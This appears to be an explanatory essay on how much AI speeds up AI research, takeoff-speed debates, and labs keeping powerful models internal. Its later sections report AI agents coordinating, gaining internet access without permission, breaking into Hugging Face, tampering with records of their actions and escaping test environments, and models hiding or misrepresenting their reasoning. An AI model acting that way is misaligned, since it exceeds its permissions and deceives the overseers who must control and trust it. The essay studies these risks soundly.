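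The share of research tasks that AI does, how much it speeds up researchers, and how much it speeds up AI progress are three different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI progress speeds up much less than the researchers do. Researchers still need computing power for experiments, and progress comes partly from training each generation of models on more computers, not only from better software.

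Suppose AI completely takes over 26 of every 100 hours of researchers' work, gives no help with the rest, and needs none of their time. The researchers then finish in 74 hours, so they are 1.35 times as fast. Cotra's simple model treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.16, the square root of 1.35. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 1.08 times as fast.

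| Share of research work automated | Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.16 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.21 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.24 times | 1.62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.16 times | 2.08 times |

Automating the first 25% of the work raises the pace of progress by 8%. Going from 80% to 90% automated raises it by more than 25%, because this halves the work left to people. The pace might therefore hardly change for a long time and then rise quickly as automation nears completion.

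Researchers disagree about how much faster people must work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times and criticises an Anthropic estimate that implied about 40 times. Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must keep getting faster to maintain the new pace.

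### How much faster are the researchers?

In the best-known controlled study, METR gave experienced open-source programmers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With tools from February to June 2025, the programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), although they believed it had saved them time.

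METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer considers the results reliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers in ten and makes no difference to the others. If the five who benefit stay away, the trial finds no effect, although the average saving across all ten is 25%. METR (2026) also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, and had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it could not say by how much.

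Surveys give larger numbers. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. They estimated that they had produced 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, around when the first trial found a slowdown. The trial covered different people, but the contrast is a good reason to suspect that people overestimate their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with similar weaknesses and a small sample.

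In a July note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the research speed-up implied by the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that each line of code was worth as much as before. Under a standard economic formula, they would then be 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83, times as productive. If extra code were useful only with a proportional increase in their other work, researchers would at most have doubled their code output, by moving the time saved on coding to that other work. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that they found some use for the extra code. But the assumption about quality is doubtful, since AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

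### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can explain the acceleration even if AI systems did no research.

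The best evidence of a later acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period already included most of the faster growth that Epoch AI had found.

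Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they are. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

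METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. If the guess is right, then in the simple model above AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires researchers to work nearly seven times as fast. The 26% share of work that AI leads is far too small to explain that speedup by itself, so much of the gain would have to come from work in which AI only collaborates.

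Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Earlier cuts had made the acceleration look smaller, so these cuts did not necessarily hide weaknesses. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

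A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's assessment, judged that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for one but were probably approaching it. They relied on the July estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that productivity rises 9% with each point on Epoch AI's index. An intelligence explosion would need a rise of 15% per point.

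Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold gain at the time, and Cotra reports that staff now informally estimate a gain of about 12 times. If both figures are right, the gain per point has since exceeded 15%, unless the company's models have improved by eight points or more. But both figures are self-reports, which METR's first trial gave reason to distrust. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

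## Can AI advance fast while society changes slowly?

How fast AI improves and how fast society adapts are separate questions, and people who agree about one often disagree about the other. Each can be fast or slow, which gives four possible futures. The table uses hospitals in the late 2030s as an example.

| | Hospitals adapt slowly | Hospitals adapt quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | AI reads scans a little better than today, and some hospitals use it | AI is only a little better than today, but hospitals have rearranged most of their work around it |
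| AI improves quickly | AI diagnoses better than any doctor, but most patients still see only doctors | AI diagnoses nearly everyone, and doctors do different work |

### Who expects which future?

In October 2025, Karpathy expected both AI progress and social change to be slow, with AGI a decade away and no change in economic growth. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how both could be fast. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share it, because these critics also treat the pace of AI progress as almost the only thing that matters for safety.

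Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI capability to grow quickly and society to change more slowly. But they expect this rapid progress mostly on tasks with easily checked answers. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

In this future, society can fall very far behind without institutions getting any slower. Suppose institutions always take ten years to make full use of a new system. If AI's time horizon doubles every five years, the systems in full use have a quarter of the time horizon of the best ones. If it doubles every year, they have about a thousandth.

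Few people expect AI to improve slowly and society to change quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, comes closest, though he does not expect progress to be slow by everyday standards. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. He thinks this weaker system would already transform the world.

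### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano also proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In the wording AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He similarly expects output to double over eight years before it doubles over two.

World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so it takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, close to the 20% threshold that forecasters often use for transformative AI. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be one of the largest economic changes in history. It fits the claim that AGI changes little at first only if "at first" means the years before the four-year doubling begins.

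Bostrom uses "slow" differently. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A takeoff that passed Christiano's test within five years would be only moderate by Bostrom's standard.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses arithmetic to illustrate how sudden a slow takeoff could seem. It assumes that AI can replace people at any work and that AI's total output triples every year. The table applies these assumptions to a world where people's output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

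| Year | People's output | AI's output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

This is a slow takeoff because world output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, before it first doubles in a single year. In year 1, many people would probably have taken 6% growth for an ordinary boom, but four years later the economy is more than four times as large.

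If AI's output instead grew tenfold every year, the takeoff would be fast. The first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people do, and world output would have risen by about a quarter in the four years before. Both calculations leave out bottleneck tasks, which would slow growth.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI system crosses some threshold of ability. That system would then very quickly become superintelligent and probably kill everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, but doubts that their effects will be proportional to their abilities. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains built much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

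Yudkowsky also thinks that institutions, such as the regulators who approve vaccines, will keep weaker systems from having much effect, and that only a system that could get around them would change the world quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same reason for slow change, so they and Yudkowsky expect the years before the threshold to look similar. But he expects a catastrophe afterwards, and they doubt that any such threshold exists.

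AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a good reply to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select apes for what people are good at, whereas developers try to make every model useful, so an AI somewhat below human level should be much more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts also found that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology. It had verified only about five, but still leaves open whether AGI will bring one.

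Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small difference in the material can greatly change the result. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 22 million neutrons after 10,000 generations.

But neutron generations last a fraction of a second, while training a new AI model can take three months. At that pace, a factor of 1.001 per generation would take more than 170 years to produce a doubling. Crossing the threshold leads to sudden growth only if the factor soon rises well above 1 or the generations are very short. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

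### Would quiet years favour either view?

Yudkowsky expects little to change in the years before the threshold, and so do people who expect AI to spread over decades, so years of little change don't favor either view over the other. They count against Christiano's view only if the kind of takeoff he expects should already be visible, and that may not be the case for some time.

Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning roughly a thousandth of world output in July 2026. If this is a fair measure of everything AI produces, and it triples every year, AI would reach year 0 of the table at the end of 2028, when growth would be only about 4%. The first one-year doubling would begin around the end of 2032. Two more years of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence against a slow takeoff.

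Whether a takeoff counts as fast also depends on when superintelligence arrives, which Patel thinks could be in 2027. If it did arrive then, and world output doubled within a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling beforehand, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. If factories and experiments instead held the economy back for several years after superintelligence, the takeoff would be slow by the same test. A test based on output cannot distinguish gradual progress in AI from a gradual response to it.

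Rapid economic growth would be stronger evidence about which view is right than little economic change would be. Yudkowsky has accepted that growth of around 10% a year, clearly caused by widespread use of AI, would look much more like Christiano's prediction than his own. No comparable observation could confirm Yudkowsky's view before AI reaches the threshold. But AI's current revenue is already some evidence against a strong version of his view, in which systems below the threshold are about as useful as chimpanzees.

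### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public statistics mostly reflect the AI systems that people are allowed to use. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

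The proof would have had few immediate uses even if a person had found it, so it is poor evidence that society adopts AI slowly. But it indicates that Anthropic had a system with abilities its customers could not yet buy.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Researchers have had trouble containing or controlling the models in tests, and some of the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. Mills adds that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in almost every field.

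Companies had been holding models back for months. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its skill at hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and other work but that it did not plan to release. OpenAI released Astra more widely, but at first limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

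If a company withholds a model, other firms cannot adopt it, but the company's own researchers can use it to build a better one. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every four months. If companies release each model six months after finishing it, the best public model has a time horizon about a third as long as that of the companies' best. If they wait a year, it is an eighth as long. The economy might then change little because a few companies withheld their best models, even if everyone else was eager to adopt AI.

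Outsiders might not know how large the gap was. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must report.

A company that withholds its models can also turn gradual progress into a sudden change for everyone else. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which spreads gradually because everybody already has one that is nearly as good. But if a company kept three generations of models to itself and then released the fourth, people would get something far better than what they had. They would experience a jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects, even though the company's models had improved smoothly.

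There are reasons to think the gap will stay fairly small. Model 2 was a smaller improvement than Mythos was over Opus 4.6. Companies need paying customers, and if one holds back a model, a rival may release a similar one. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones, though the estimate presumably covers only closed models that outsiders could test.

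A model can also affect people who cannot use it. Mills mentions that companies could keep their best models internal and sell products based on them. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026) reports that unreleased models found weaknesses in current encryption, which would matter to anyone who banks online.

Developers could limit the gap by releasing a new model to everybody before using it for automated research. Altman mentioned this idea in December, but Sanders quotes him as saying that limits on self-improvement seem "more important."

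### Do the dangers come after AGI?

Altman suggested in 2024 that many of the safety concerns about AGI would arise only later. An incident in July 2026 is a useful check on this. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated with each other, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

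These agents were not superintelligent by Altman's proposed definition, and OpenAI did not announce the "AGI era" until September. So the concern that AI systems might act outside their developers' control became real before OpenAI said it had reached AGI.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also got out of their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced new safety practices for Astra in August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

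Altman could fairly reply that he was talking about many of the concerns, not all, and that a break-in is much less serious than losing control of a superintelligence. The worst dangers may still lie ahead. But misuse and accidents, which OpenAI warned about in 2023, do not require superintelligence, and the dangers now seem more likely to grow with capability than to appear mostly at a later stage. Altman's prediction about daily life has held up better, since most people's lives went on as usual after the break-in.

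### Would slow change leave time to prepare?

Slow social change is reassuring only if dangers also develop slowly. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would make threats arrive faster than society could prepare for them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

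Chan and his colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, since AI can speed up both. But this requires defenders to use AI. Slow adoption may protect jobs for a while, but it increases the danger from attacks. A hospital that takes a year to approve new software remains exposed for that year, while criminals can use new tools without approval.

Chan and colleagues also give several reasons why society might have more time. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Even a system that surpassed people at everything would have to wait for experimental results, suppliers of specialised materials and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that adoption usually lags invention by decades in fields where mistakes can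 kill people.

These limits slow some things more than others. New drugs and many weapons require laboratories and factories, but a cyberattack can run on existing computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no new materials and acted without permission. A bank may have to satisfy its regulator before it lets AI approve loans, whereas an AI company can usually use a new model for its own research without asking anyone.

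Governments can also easily waste any extra time. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. If a government doesn't start on them until AI has visibly changed employment or growth, slow adoption will delay its preparations too.
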